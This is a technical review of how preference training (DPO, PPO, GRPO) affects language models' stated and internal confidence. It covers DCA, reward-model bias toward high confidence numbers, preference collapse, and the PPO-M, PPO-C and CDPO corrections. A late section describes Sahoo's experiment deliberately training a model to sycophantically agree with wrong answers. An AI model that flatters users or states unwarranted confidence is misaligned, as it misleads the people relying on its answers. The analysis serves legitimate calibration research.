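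Nevertheless, the standard deviation of the gap improved for both models on average. For Llama it fell by almost half while the mean gap grew by six points. The reason is clear from the formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a difference, where $s$ is stated and $i$ internal confidence:

$$\text{Var}(s - i) = \text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(i) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s, i)$$

If stated confidence becomes constant, the first and last terms vanish and only the variation in internal confidence remains. Suppose both signals have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.2. The standard deviation of the gap is then 31.6 points, and it would fall to 25 if stated confidence collapsed to a constant. The value of the constant doesn't matter, so a model that always states 5% gets the same score as one that always states 95%.

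If stated and internal confidence have equal spreads, a collapse in stated confidence lowers the standard deviation of the gap between them whenever their correlation is below 0.5. Before training, none of the three models had a rank correlation above 0.46 on any question set. Zhang and colleagues caution that a low standard deviation is only useful if the mean gap is also low. Taken alone, though, the standard deviation can improve because a model has collapsed, which is the failure they suspected in Gemma.

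Mistral's results also show how far alignment and calibration can diverge. After training, it answered 49% of MMLU questions correctly. If it had stated 45% confidence on all of them, its ECE would have been 0.04, and a researcher who looked only at ECE could have mistaken the run for a success. Yet its stated confidence was more than 50 points away from its internal confidence. The internal confidence was the less accurate of the two, since a model that is right about half the time shouldn't be 90% sure.

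### Why the models moved in different directions

The simplest explanation is that each model moved toward the numbers most common in its own chosen responses. This fits both Gemma, whose internal confidence was mostly above 90%, and Llama, whose internal confidence before training was mostly between 25% and 50%. Llama seems to have learned the usual range of its targets without learning which number went with which question.

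This explanation fits Mistral less well. The appendix describes its internal confidence as leaning more heavily toward high values after training, which suggests that many of its targets were already high. Its stated confidence probably didn't start out low either. When Cacioli tested a Mistral 7B model, it stated at least 50% confidence on more than 95% of its answers. A model with high stated confidence and many high targets would have no obvious reason to settle at 40–50%.

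Training may have suppressed Mistral's usual numbers without making the chosen ones much more likely. According to Hugging Face, DPO usually works more by making rejected responses less likely than by making chosen ones more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports an extreme case in a small model, Pythia-410M. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90, but the loss still improved because that of the rejected responses fell by 26.35. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85.

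In DCA, the rejected number is the one the model wrote, so suppressing it frees a lot of probability. The chosen numbers differ from question to question, and each may gain little. A middling number that is plausible for any question could then become the most likely output. This is a guess, because the Pythia experiment used the standard DPO loss and ordinary conversations. Zhang and colleagues could have tested it by tracking the probabilities of the chosen and rejected numbers during training.

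### Why internal confidence moved as well

DCA takes its targets from the model as it was before training. But training also changed the internal confidence of two of the models. After training, Mistral had more answers with an internal confidence between 75% and 100%, and Llama's internal confidence had risen from mostly 25–50% to mostly 50–100%.

This accounts for much of Llama's bad result. Its stated confidence moved to roughly where its internal confidence had been, while its internal confidence rose. The researchers measured the final gap against the new internal confidence, which is the right comparison for anyone using the trained model. The gap might well have shrunk if measured against the old internal confidence. One remedy would be to generate new pairs at intervals during training so that the targets match the model's current internal confidence.

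The loss shouldn't directly change the probability of the answer letter, and therefore shouldn't directly change internal confidence. Both responses in a pair have the same letter after the same prompt, so the letter's probability cancels in $\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)$. However, the model uses the same weights to produce the letter and the stated confidence, so an update that changes the stated confidence can also change the letter's probability, and nothing in the loss prevents this.

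The cancellation may also have been incomplete. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a version of the IPO loss that averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, whereas the standard DPO loss adds them. If "100%" takes one more token than "62%", averaging gives the letter slightly more weight in the shorter response. When that response is the chosen one, raising the letter's probability slightly lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which version of the training software they used, so this may not apply to their runs.

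Training changed the models' answers. Llama's accuracy rose on every question set, for example from 47% to 64% on OpenBookQA and from 40% to 50% on MMLU. Mistral's fell on every set, for example from 33% to 21% on TruthfulQA and from 56% to 49% on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong answers among the chosen responses may have harmed accuracy, but Llama's accuracy rose even though its pairs also contained wrong answers. These shifts make it harder to compare the models' confidence before and after training, because the confidence no longer refers to the same answers.

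### What the experiment left open

Zhang and colleagues reported only accuracy and the agreement between the two confidence signals. They could also have computed AUROC before and after training without running the models again, because they had already collected each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was right. Without AUROC, it is unknown whether DCA made Gemma's stated confidence better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Matching internal confidence more closely would help only to the extent that internal confidence itself separates them.

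They also didn't compare Gemma's mean gap with that of a baseline that states the same high number on every question. In the example with 100 answers, always stating 98% gives a mean gap of 2.8 points, hardly worse than the trained model's 2.6. Since most of Gemma's internal confidence was above 90%, a constant answer might also have come close to Gemma's 5.03. If it did, the fall from 9.91 to 5.03 would be weak evidence that Gemma had learned anything about individual questions.

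The researchers also didn't train Gemma on a balanced set of pairs, with as many low internal confidences as high ones, which would have tested their hypothesis directly. Without that test, and with only one training run per model, the experiment shows that DCA can bring two confidence signals closer together in one model and drive them apart in others, but not how much of Gemma's gain came from a collapse.

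A later experiment suggests that the balance between high and low confidence targets can matter a lot. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Under his original plan, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most frequent answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the model stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of its answers.

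He then trained on all 2,000 questions, which restored the low targets, and AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the same targets at random among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so low targets helped only when they were attached to the right questions.

Accuracy fell from 57% to about 50% in both unshuffled runs, so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain why only one of them learned to discriminate. But the successful run was an unplanned follow-up on a single model, and it had almost twice as many training examples. After training, the model also almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Unlike DCA, the method used the correct answers to set its targets, so the result doesn't show that balanced pairs would have given Gemma-2-9B the same ability.

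## Why does preference training push confidence toward the top of the scale?

DCA lowered the stated confidence of two of its three models, but its training pairs were unusual. Confidence more often goes up after ordinary preference training, and there are three plausible reasons. Reward models may score a response higher if it states high confidence. Preference training may exaggerate the preferences in its data, so that a slight lead for one answer turns into near-certainty. And if most of the preferred responses contain a high number, a model can fit most of its training pairs by writing a high number every time. The first reason has the best evidence, because researchers have measured the bias in reward models directly.

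### Reward models that favor high numbers

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two open models before and after preference training. A Llama 3 8B model was trained with PPO, and Tulu 2 7B with DPO. The models answered commonsense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings covered more of the scale before preference training than after, when most were near the top. Five other question sets showed the same trend.

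To find the cause, the researchers turned to RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better (chosen) and a worse (rejected) response. They appended a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the responses, with high numbers between 7 and 10 and low numbers between 0 and 3. They then counted which response got the higher score in four conditions:

- **No numbers.** The chosen response usually won, as it should.
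- **Chosen response with a low number, rejected response with a high one.** Many more rejected responses won than before.
- **The same chosen response with a high and a low number.** The high number usually won.
- **The same rejected response with a high and a low number.** The high number usually won here too.

Only the comparison of rejected responses clearly shows a bias, because a sensible judge would also prefer high confidence on a good answer but not on a bad one. Even the rejected comparison is imperfect, since a rejected response in RewardBench is worse than its partner but not necessarily wrong. The low numbers were also very low, so the test doesn't show whether a 10 beats an 8.

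Every reward model that Leng and colleagues tested had the bias, to varying degrees. It weakened but persisted when they removed the instruction to give a confidence rating. They also note that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn the bias from such scores. Human raters may prefer confident-sounding text, but the experiment doesn't test that.

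One of the tested models was Tulu 2 7B after DPO. Its score for a response is $\beta \log \rho(y)$ from the DPO loss. When two copies of a response differ only in the confidence number at the end, the terms for the shared text cancel, as in the DCA pairs, and the difference in their scores depends only on how much DPO changed the probability of each number. A higher score for the high number therefore means that DPO made high numbers more likely relative to low ones, even after poor responses.

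A biased reward model doesn't necessarily cause a collapse, because ordinary prompts don't ask for confidence and the bias may rarely affect the reward. Leng and colleagues ran PPO on Llama 3 8B twice with the same reward model. In one run, no training prompt asked for confidence. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer.

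The table gives results for the model before PPO, after PPO without confidence prompts, and after PPO with them. The models had to answer without showing any reasoning. The average confidence column shows accuracy plus ECE, an estimate that is exact if a model is overconfident in every bin.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence (estimate) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.87 → 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.093 → 0.068 → 0.096 | 0.97 → 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.61 → 0.65 → 0.50 |
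| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 → 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.208 → 0.173 → 0.222 | 0.93 → 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.59 → 0.58 → 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.41 → 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.461 → 0.425 → 0.548 | 0.87 → 0.89 → 0.99 | 0.55 → 0.54 → 0.52 |
| MMLU (professional subjects) | 0.48 → 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.431 → 0.408 → 0.495 | 0.91 → 0.91 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Object counting | 0.48 → 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.505 → 0.508 → 0.497 | 0.99 → 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.50 → 0.50 |
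| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.12 → 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.861 → 0.884 → 0.895 | 0.98 → 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.50 → 0.50 |

Without confidence prompts, PPO raised the estimated average stated confidence on all six sets, but by less than two percentage points. The resulting model's ECE fell on four of the six sets, although Leng and colleagues describe plain PPO as harmful to calibration. Accuracy rose on those four by slightly more than ECE fell, so the better answers account for the lower ECE.

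With confidence prompts, the model collapsed to giving 10 out of 10 for nearly everything, and AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on every set. On GSM8K and object counting, accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, as the formula $|c - a|$ predicts for a model that always states 100%.

ECE could improve substantially even with the same collapse. When the models reasoned step by step on GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.255 after PPO with confidence prompts. Accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while AUROC fell slightly, from 0.514 to 0.504.

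These two runs are the best available evidence that a biased reward model can cause a collapse, because they used the same starting model and reward model and differed in whether the reward model's input included the stated confidence. But there was only one run of each kind. The starting model's average confidence was also between 87% and 99%, so most of the overconfidence predated preference training.

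The collapse was less complete in Mistral-7B, the other model in the study. After PPO with confidence prompts, its estimated average confidence was between 92% and 100%, up by three points at most, and AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.57. This may be because the researchers trained it with a learning rate one fifth as high and a starting penalty for diverging from the original model five times as strong. The two models also had different reward models, which may explain part of the difference.

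Ordinary DPO seems to raise confidence without necessarily harming discrimination. Leng and colleagues also evaluated a Llama 3 8B model before and after other developers trained it with DPO. By the same estimate, its average confidence rose by one to five points on each of the six sets, but its AUROC rose slightly on five of them. A Mistral-7B model's average confidence changed by less than one point.

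### Preference collapse

The second explanation concerns internal confidence. Xiao and colleagues argue that preference training makes a model favor the chosen response more strongly than people do. If $P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ is the share of people who prefer response $y_w$ to $y_l$, the trained model typically satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

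The left side is the probability that the model produces the preferred response, given that it produces one of these two. If 70% of people prefer $y_w$, a model that reflected their opinions would produce $y_w$ 70% of the time and $y_l$ 30% of the time. A model with *preference collapse* might produce $y_w$ 99% of the time.

The DPO loss shows how large the overshoot can be. Suppose the training data contain both orders of a pair in the right proportion, with $y_w$ winning a share $p$ of the comparisons. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)]) = p$, which rearranges to

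$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p$ = 0.7 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the last factor is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A model that initially gave the two responses equal probability would end up choosing $y_w$ 99.98% of the time. It would minimize the loss by fitting the human preferences perfectly, yet turn a 70% majority into near-certainty. The effect is even stronger when each pair appears in the data only once, because the loss is then computed as if every preference were unanimous.

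Xiao and colleagues argue that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions. The model puts most of its probability on one option, so its internal confidence rises on right and wrong answers alike. A method such as DCA would inherit the inflated values.

The evidence fits this account but doesn't rule out others. Xiao and colleagues measured an ECE between 0.14 and 0.20 in four models after RLHF or DPO, on a mixture of three multiple-choice datasets. They chose these models for their poor calibration, and the official Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. The study didn't vary the strength of the preference training or measure whether models with more preference collapse on ordinary responses were also more overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

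"Collapse" also seems too strong for these results. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so the average internal confidence of the most confident model, a Mistral-7B trained with DPO, was at most 83%. For Vicuna-7B, which was trained with RLHF, it was at most 58%. Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE in the four models, so a good part of the miscalibration was a general inflation of confidence.

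The same overshoot could affect stated confidence, because choosing between "90%" and "95%" is also a choice between responses. If a model slightly favors "95%" on most questions, exaggerating that preference would make it write "95%" more consistently. This would explain why confidence concentrates on a few values but not why those values are high, since a model that slightly favored "40%" would likewise write "40%" more consistently.

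### Training pairs with mostly high numbers

When the training pairs contain confidence figures, an imbalance among those figures may be enough to cause a collapse. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose every training pair contains the same answer twice, once with "95%" and once with "70%". In 19 of every 20 pairs, the response with "95%" is the chosen one. In the remaining pair, it is the one with "70%". Now consider a model that ignores the question and only learns to favor "95%" by the same amount everywhere. Let $t = \log\rho(\text{95\%}) - \log\rho(\text{70\%})$ be that amount. The average DPO loss is

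$$L(t) = -\tfrac{19}{20}\log\sigma(\beta t) - \tfrac{1}{20}\log\sigma(-\beta t)$$

The loss is 0.693 at the start, when $t$ = 0, and falls to a minimum of 0.199 at $\beta t$ = log 19. Reaching this minimum removes 71% of the loss without the model learning anything about which questions are hard for it.

How much a model can gain in this way depends on the balance of the pairs:

| Share of pairs that prefer "95%" | Lowest loss without reading the question | Share of loss removed |
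|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.500 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 53% |
| 95% | 0.199 | 71% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 92% |

The remaining loss can only fall if the model learns which questions warrant the lower number. That incentive is present from the start, but at first nearly all the pairs favor "95%". With $\beta$ = 0.1, by the time the loss has fallen by almost half, training has raised the odds of "95%" over "70%" about 22,000-fold on every question, including the one in 20 where "70%" was the right choice. If training stops there, the model will have collapsed despite its good training loss.

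The IPO loss that Zhang and colleagues used for DCA limits how far the model moves, but a uniform shift lowers this loss by an even larger share. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and the same 19-to-1 split, the best uniform shift is $t$ = 4.5, which reduces the loss by 81%, from 25 to 4.75.

A uniform shift makes whichever number appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones more likely, whether it is high or low. The targets tend to be high if a model's internal confidence is high, or if they depend on correctness and the model is usually right. But if a model already writes "95%" on almost every question and the pairs mostly reject it, a uniform shift makes "95%" less likely, which may partly explain Mistral's results under DCA.

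The closest experimental support is the collapse that Cacioli observed after SFT on mostly high targets. SFT has a similar shortcut, since a model can reduce its loss by making the most common target more likely for every input.

### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* compared three training methods, using each to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 samples from seven tasks. The methods were SFT, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

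Internal confidence on classification and multiple-choice questions was measured as the probability of the chosen label. For math and trivia questions, the model was asked whether its own answer was correct, and internal confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
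| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly did better than GRPO and DPO. The paper concludes that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but its results are more mixed. ECE improved under both methods, while AUROC was essentially unchanged under GRPO and worsened only under DPO. The researchers attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which rose by 2.4 points under GRPO and 3.1 under DPO. That explains most of the fall in ECE, which was 2.8 points under GRPO and 4.6 under DPO.

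This experiment can't show that preference training pushes confidence to the top of the scale, because the model's confidence was already near the top before the new training began. Qwen3's developers had used GRPO as the last stage of its original training, and on CommonsenseQA the model's average confidence started at 1.000 in eight of the ten bins. After SFT, the bin averages ranged from 0.46 to nearly 1. The experiment does show that SFT can undo saturation and that GRPO and DPO largely leave it in place.

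The trivia results also suggest that reinforcement learning drives internal confidence toward both extremes. After GRPO, one group of answers to questions without supporting documents had an average confidence of 0.01 but was right 44% of the time, while another had an average confidence of 1.00 but was right 79% of the time.

SFT should do better than DPO because the two losses have different optima. Suppose a model judges answers that are right 70% of the time. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%. DPO raises the 7-to-3 odds to the power $1/\beta$, which is 20 at the $\beta$ = 0.05 used in this experiment. A model that started at even odds and trained to the optimum would favor "Yes" by about 23 million to one.

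The design of the DPO pairs may also have influenced the result. The chosen response was always the target from the SFT data. The rejected response was a random wrong label for classification and self-evaluation, and an empty string for math and trivia answers. The model often already assigns low probability to a random wrong label, so training against one does little to correct the mistakes the model tends to make. Training against an empty string only trains the model to give some answer. In ordinary preference data, the alternatives are plausible, and which response is better is a matter of judgment.

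DPO's lower average AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K, one of the tasks with empty strings, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Across the other six tasks, the average was 0.812 before training and 0.811 after. The empty strings may not explain the drop, though. The two trivia tasks used them too, and AUROC rose on one and fell only slightly on the other. Confidence on GSM8K also came from the self-evaluation question, which had its own pairs of "Yes" and "No", so the choice of a random wrong label made no difference there. Repeating the DPO run with the model's own wrong solutions as rejected responses would show how much the empty strings mattered.

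### A reward for agreement and certainty

If rewarding confident language inflates internal confidence, the effect should be strongest when the reward explicitly targets such language. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. Each training prompt suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. During GRPO training, the model received a reward of 1 for agreeing and −1 for disagreeing, plus a smaller bonus for words such as "certainly" and "definitely".

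The paper found no clear collapse, despite its title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 for the original model and 0.103 after sycophancy training. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time. The difference between the sycophancy-trained model and one given neutral SFT on trivia questions was 0.005, which was no more significant.

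The experiment was too weak to rule out an effect of this size. Sahoo estimates that detecting it would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The training may also have had little influence on the model, which corrected the suggested wrong answer in two of the three prompts Sahoo checked beforehand. The bonus for certainty was also small, about 0.09 for each different word on the list.

The result also concerns internal confidence, although the training rewarded confident words. Sahoo measured the probabilities of the answer letters and didn't ask the model to state a confidence. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that rewarding confident language affects internal confidence, but it isn't evidence against the bias that Leng and colleagues found in scores for stated confidence.

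### The chat format and instruction tuning as a whole

Some of the overconfidence depends on how researchers ask the model for its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of training from that of the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant messages. The study tested six open models on MMLU, each as a base model, an instruction-tuned model without the template, and an instruction-tuned model with it.

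Instruction tuning raised the ECE of internal confidence by 13.1 points on average, and the template added another 2.7. Training was therefore the main cause, but its effect ranged from 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 points for Gemma 3 4B. "Instruction tuning" here includes both SFT and whatever preference training or reinforcement learning the developers used, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

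The researchers then presented each of a question's four options, right or wrong, as an answer either in the assistant's own earlier message or in the user's message. On average, the models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message. The gap was 27 points when the models chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with gaps of 11 and 22 points. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for part of the difference.

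Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". It matters for explanations based on preference training because the same model, with the same weights, gives quite different confidences for the same answer. Part of a model's high confidence comes from the usual setup, in which it rates what it has just said. Comparing models before and after preference training can confuse the effect of training with the effect of this setup if only the trained model uses the chat format.

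Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model that took the alternatives into account would have confidences that add up to about 100%. For answers in the assistant's message, the confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. Gemma 3 4B's stated percentages in the chat format had an ECE of 0.713, about what a model would get by giving every option 96%, since only a quarter of the options are right.

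High default values also appear in much longer answers. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. When asked for the probability that their answers were correct, most models used only a few scores, mainly high ones. Among instruction-tuned models, these scores had no visible relationship to accuracy. The gpt-oss models, OpenAI's open reasoning models, did somewhat better on the hardest questions.

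In a separate test of answer-letter probabilities, Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, while their base versions did not. They call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence, which can leave the ranking of answers intact.

The exceptions suggest that training a chatbot doesn't inevitably produce high confidence. Mistral's instruction-tuned models did not polarize like the others. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options before answering and kept their probabilities spread out, while gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and polarized. These differences tracked the developer more than model size or architecture. Müller and colleagues suspect the training pipeline, but the developers haven't disclosed enough about their pipelines to show whether preference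 training, SFT or the style of reasoning is responsible.

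## Do corrected forms of preference training improve calibration or only move the peak?

Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favor high stated confidence, also designed three corrections: PPO-M, PPO-C and CDPO. All three lower ECE in nearly every published test. Only CDPO, which is based on DPO, also raises AUROC in every test. PPO-M and PPO-C often lower the model's usual confidence without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones.

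### How the three corrections work

*PPO-M* corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. Leng and colleagues took pairs of a chosen and a rejected response and made two copies of each response, one ending in a high confidence (7 to 10) and one in a low confidence (0 to 3). They then fine-tuned the reward model on these four versions with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_w,\text{high})-R(y_w,\text{low})\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_l,\text{low})-R(y_l,\text{high})\bigr)\bigr]$$

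where $R$ is the reward model's score. The loss falls when the high number scores better after a chosen response and the low number scores better after a rejected one.

This design removes a shortcut available with unbalanced training pairs. The high number wins exactly half of the comparisons, so a reward model can't reduce the loss by giving high numbers the same bonus everywhere and has to take response quality into account.

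The correction only partly worked. Before it, the Llama reward model preferred the high number after 97% of chosen responses and 94% of rejected ones. Afterwards, the figures were 64% and 38%, so it still preferred the wrong number more than a third of the time for both chosen and rejected responses. The training pairs also don't show whether a 10 should score higher than a 9, because they only contrast numbers from opposite ends of the scale.

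*PPO-C* leaves the reward model as it is. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a score $\hat r$ for the rest, and adjusts that score:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence, rescaled from 0–10 to 0–1, and $\Delta$ is a running average of recent scores. The researchers set the strength $w$ to 2, which simplifies the formula to $r = \Delta + 2s(\hat r-\Delta)$. Stated confidence works like the stake in a bet that the answer will score above average. If the average is 1 and an answer scores 3, a stated confidence of 10 earns a reward of 5 and a stated confidence of 0 earns 1. If the answer scores −1, stating 10 earns −3 and stating 0 earns 1.

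This bet doesn't reward calibration. Because the reward is linear in $s$, the best choice is 10 when the answer's expected score is above average and 0 when it isn't, never an intermediate value such as 7. Scoring above average also differs from being correct. If a model gets 90% of its answers right, many of those correct answers may still score below average.

The bet can even cause a collapse if $\Delta$ is too low. In one run, Leng and colleagues kept $\Delta$ at its initial value instead of updating it. The Llama model's accuracy and ECE on GSM8K then added up to exactly 1 and its AUROC was 0.50, which is what would happen if it always stated a confidence of 10. Scores probably rose above the fixed value during training, so that high confidence was nearly always rewarded.

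*CDPO* applies the PPO-M comparisons directly to the language model. With $S(y)=\beta\log\rho(y)$, the score implied by DPO, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma(S(y_w)-S(y_l)) + w\log\sigma(S(y_w,\text{high})-S(y_w,\text{low})) + w\log\sigma(S(y_l,\text{low})-S(y_l,\text{high}))\bigr]$$

The first term of CDPO's loss is the ordinary DPO loss, which preserves the model's existing preferences. Each of the other terms compares two copies of the same response that differ only in stated confidence. DCA's pairs had the same form, but in CDPO the preferred copy has the higher confidence in half the pairs and the lower confidence in the other half, depending on the quality of the response.

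### ECE improved more consistently than AUROC

Leng and colleagues tested PPO-M and PPO-C on two models and six question sets, with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 tests. They report that both methods consistently achieve lower ECE and higher AUROC than the alternatives.

The claim about ECE is right. Compared with plain PPO, PPO-M lowered ECE in 23 of 24 tests and PPO-C lowered it in all 24. But PPO-M raised AUROC in only 13 tests, twice by just 0.0001, and PPO-C raised it in 16.

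The table gives averages over the six question sets, calculated from the published results. The "PPO with prompts" column shows the run in which some training prompts included a request for confidence but the reward model was uncorrected. PPO-M and PPO-C used the same prompts, so this run is the closest control for them.

| Model and answer style | Measure | Plain PPO | PPO with prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
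|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, direct | ECE | 0.411 | 0.459 | 0.375 | 0.334 |
| | AUROC | 0.545 | 0.506 | 0.556 | 0.542 |
| Llama 3 8B, step by step | ECE | 0.298 | 0.348 | 0.256 | 0.208 |
| | AUROC | 0.579 | 0.538 | 0.573 | 0.575 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | ECE | 0.401 | 0.412 | 0.327 | 0.353 |
| | AUROC | 0.540 | 0.536 | 0.516 | 0.539 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | ECE | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.272 | 0.296 |
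| | AUROC | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.602 | 0.596 |

For Llama, both methods undid the damage from the confidence prompts but only brought AUROC back to about the level of plain PPO. For Mistral with direct answers, PPO-M had the lowest ECE but also the lowest AUROC. Only Mistral with step-by-step reasoning improved clearly on both measures.

For Llama with direct answers, raising PPO-C's strength setting $w$ from 0.5 to 2 also lowered average ECE from 0.410 to 0.334, but discrimination did not change, with an average AUROC of 0.542 at both settings.

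### Mistral-7B and the constant 9 out of 10

PPO-M achieved its lowest ECE with Mistral-7B on SciQ with direct answers, at 0.011 compared with 0.097 under plain PPO. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 88.8%, but AUROC fell from 0.550 to 0.509. With only 112 wrong answers, that AUROC is indistinguishable from chance.

A model with the same answers that always stated 9 out of 10 would have an ECE of |0.9 − 0.888| = 0.012. Leng and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but their accuracy figures are enough to calculate it for every question set:

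| Question set | Accuracy (PPO-M) | ECE, plain PPO | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, always 9 out of 10 | AUROC, PPO → PPO-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.888 | 0.097 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.550 → 0.509 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.763 | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.559 → 0.530 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.607 | 0.334 | 0.245 | 0.293 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| MMLU (professional subjects) | 0.502 | 0.430 | 0.372 | 0.398 | 0.489 → 0.489 |
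| Object counting | 0.483 | 0.501 | 0.425 | 0.417 | 0.500 → 0.507 |
| GSM8K | 0.102 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.798 | 0.583 → 0.506 |

On average, a model that always stated 9 would achieve about four fifths of PPO-M's reduction in ECE. Most of the rest comes from CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU, where the PPO-M model's average confidence was somewhat lower, about 85% to 88%. Its confidence barely depended on how hard the questions were. It was about 90% on both SciQ, where the model was nearly always right, and GSM8K, where it was nearly always wrong.

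The model's average confidence on SciQ was at most 89.9% (its accuracy plus ECE), so it must have written a number lower than 9 for some answers. But those lower numbers were hardly more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

Leng and colleagues also plotted the probabilities the model assigns to different numbers when it states its confidence. The PPO model favored 10 and the PPO-M model favored 9. The plot covers TruthfulQA rather than SciQ, so it supports the idea that the peak moved from 10 to 9 on SciQ but doesn't prove it.

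### Where PPO-M improves discrimination

The same Mistral model did much better when it reasoned step by step. On SciQ, PPO-M raised AUROC from 0.579 to 0.658 and lowered ECE from 0.113 to 0.039. On GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.597 and ECE fell from 0.415 to 0.338. Accuracy rose by less than two points on either dataset. Reporting the same confidence every time can't explain these gains in AUROC.

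Reasoning may help because it gives the model more evidence about whether its answer is good. The reward model also learned from full responses, which resemble step-by-step answers more than a single letter followed by a number. However, when Llama reasoned step by step, its average AUROC was slightly lower under PPO-M than under plain PPO, so reasoning alone isn't enough. With one training run per method, some of the difference between the two models may also be due to chance.

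A change in average confidence can also accompany a real gain in discrimination. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter agent to predict whether it would succeed. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the reward, while its success rate was 0.057. The researchers attribute much of the fall in ECE and Brier score to the agent learning this low success rate. They rely on other evidence for discrimination, including AUROC early in a task, which rose by between 0.048 and 0.101, compared with 0.019 for a control rewarded only for correct format.

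### CDPO raises AUROC in every test

Leng and colleagues applied CDPO to Llama and Mistral models that other developers had already trained with DPO. They compared the resulting models with the starting models and with a control that received additional ordinary DPO on the same response pairs, without confidence numbers.

CDPO had a higher AUROC than the original DPO model in all 24 tests, by 0.062 on average, and a lower ECE in 23. The largest gains were for Mistral with step-by-step reasoning, where AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718 on GSM8K and from 0.584 to 0.762 on SciQ. CDPO's advantage over the control was slightly smaller, with a higher AUROC in 21 of the 24 tests.

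The one test in which CDPO's ECE rose shows how misleading ECE can be. These are the results for Mistral on SciQ with direct answers:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO | 0.892 | 0.085 | 0.581 |
| More ordinary DPO | 0.884 | 0.015 | 0.522 |
| CDPO | 0.890 | 0.097 | 0.724 |

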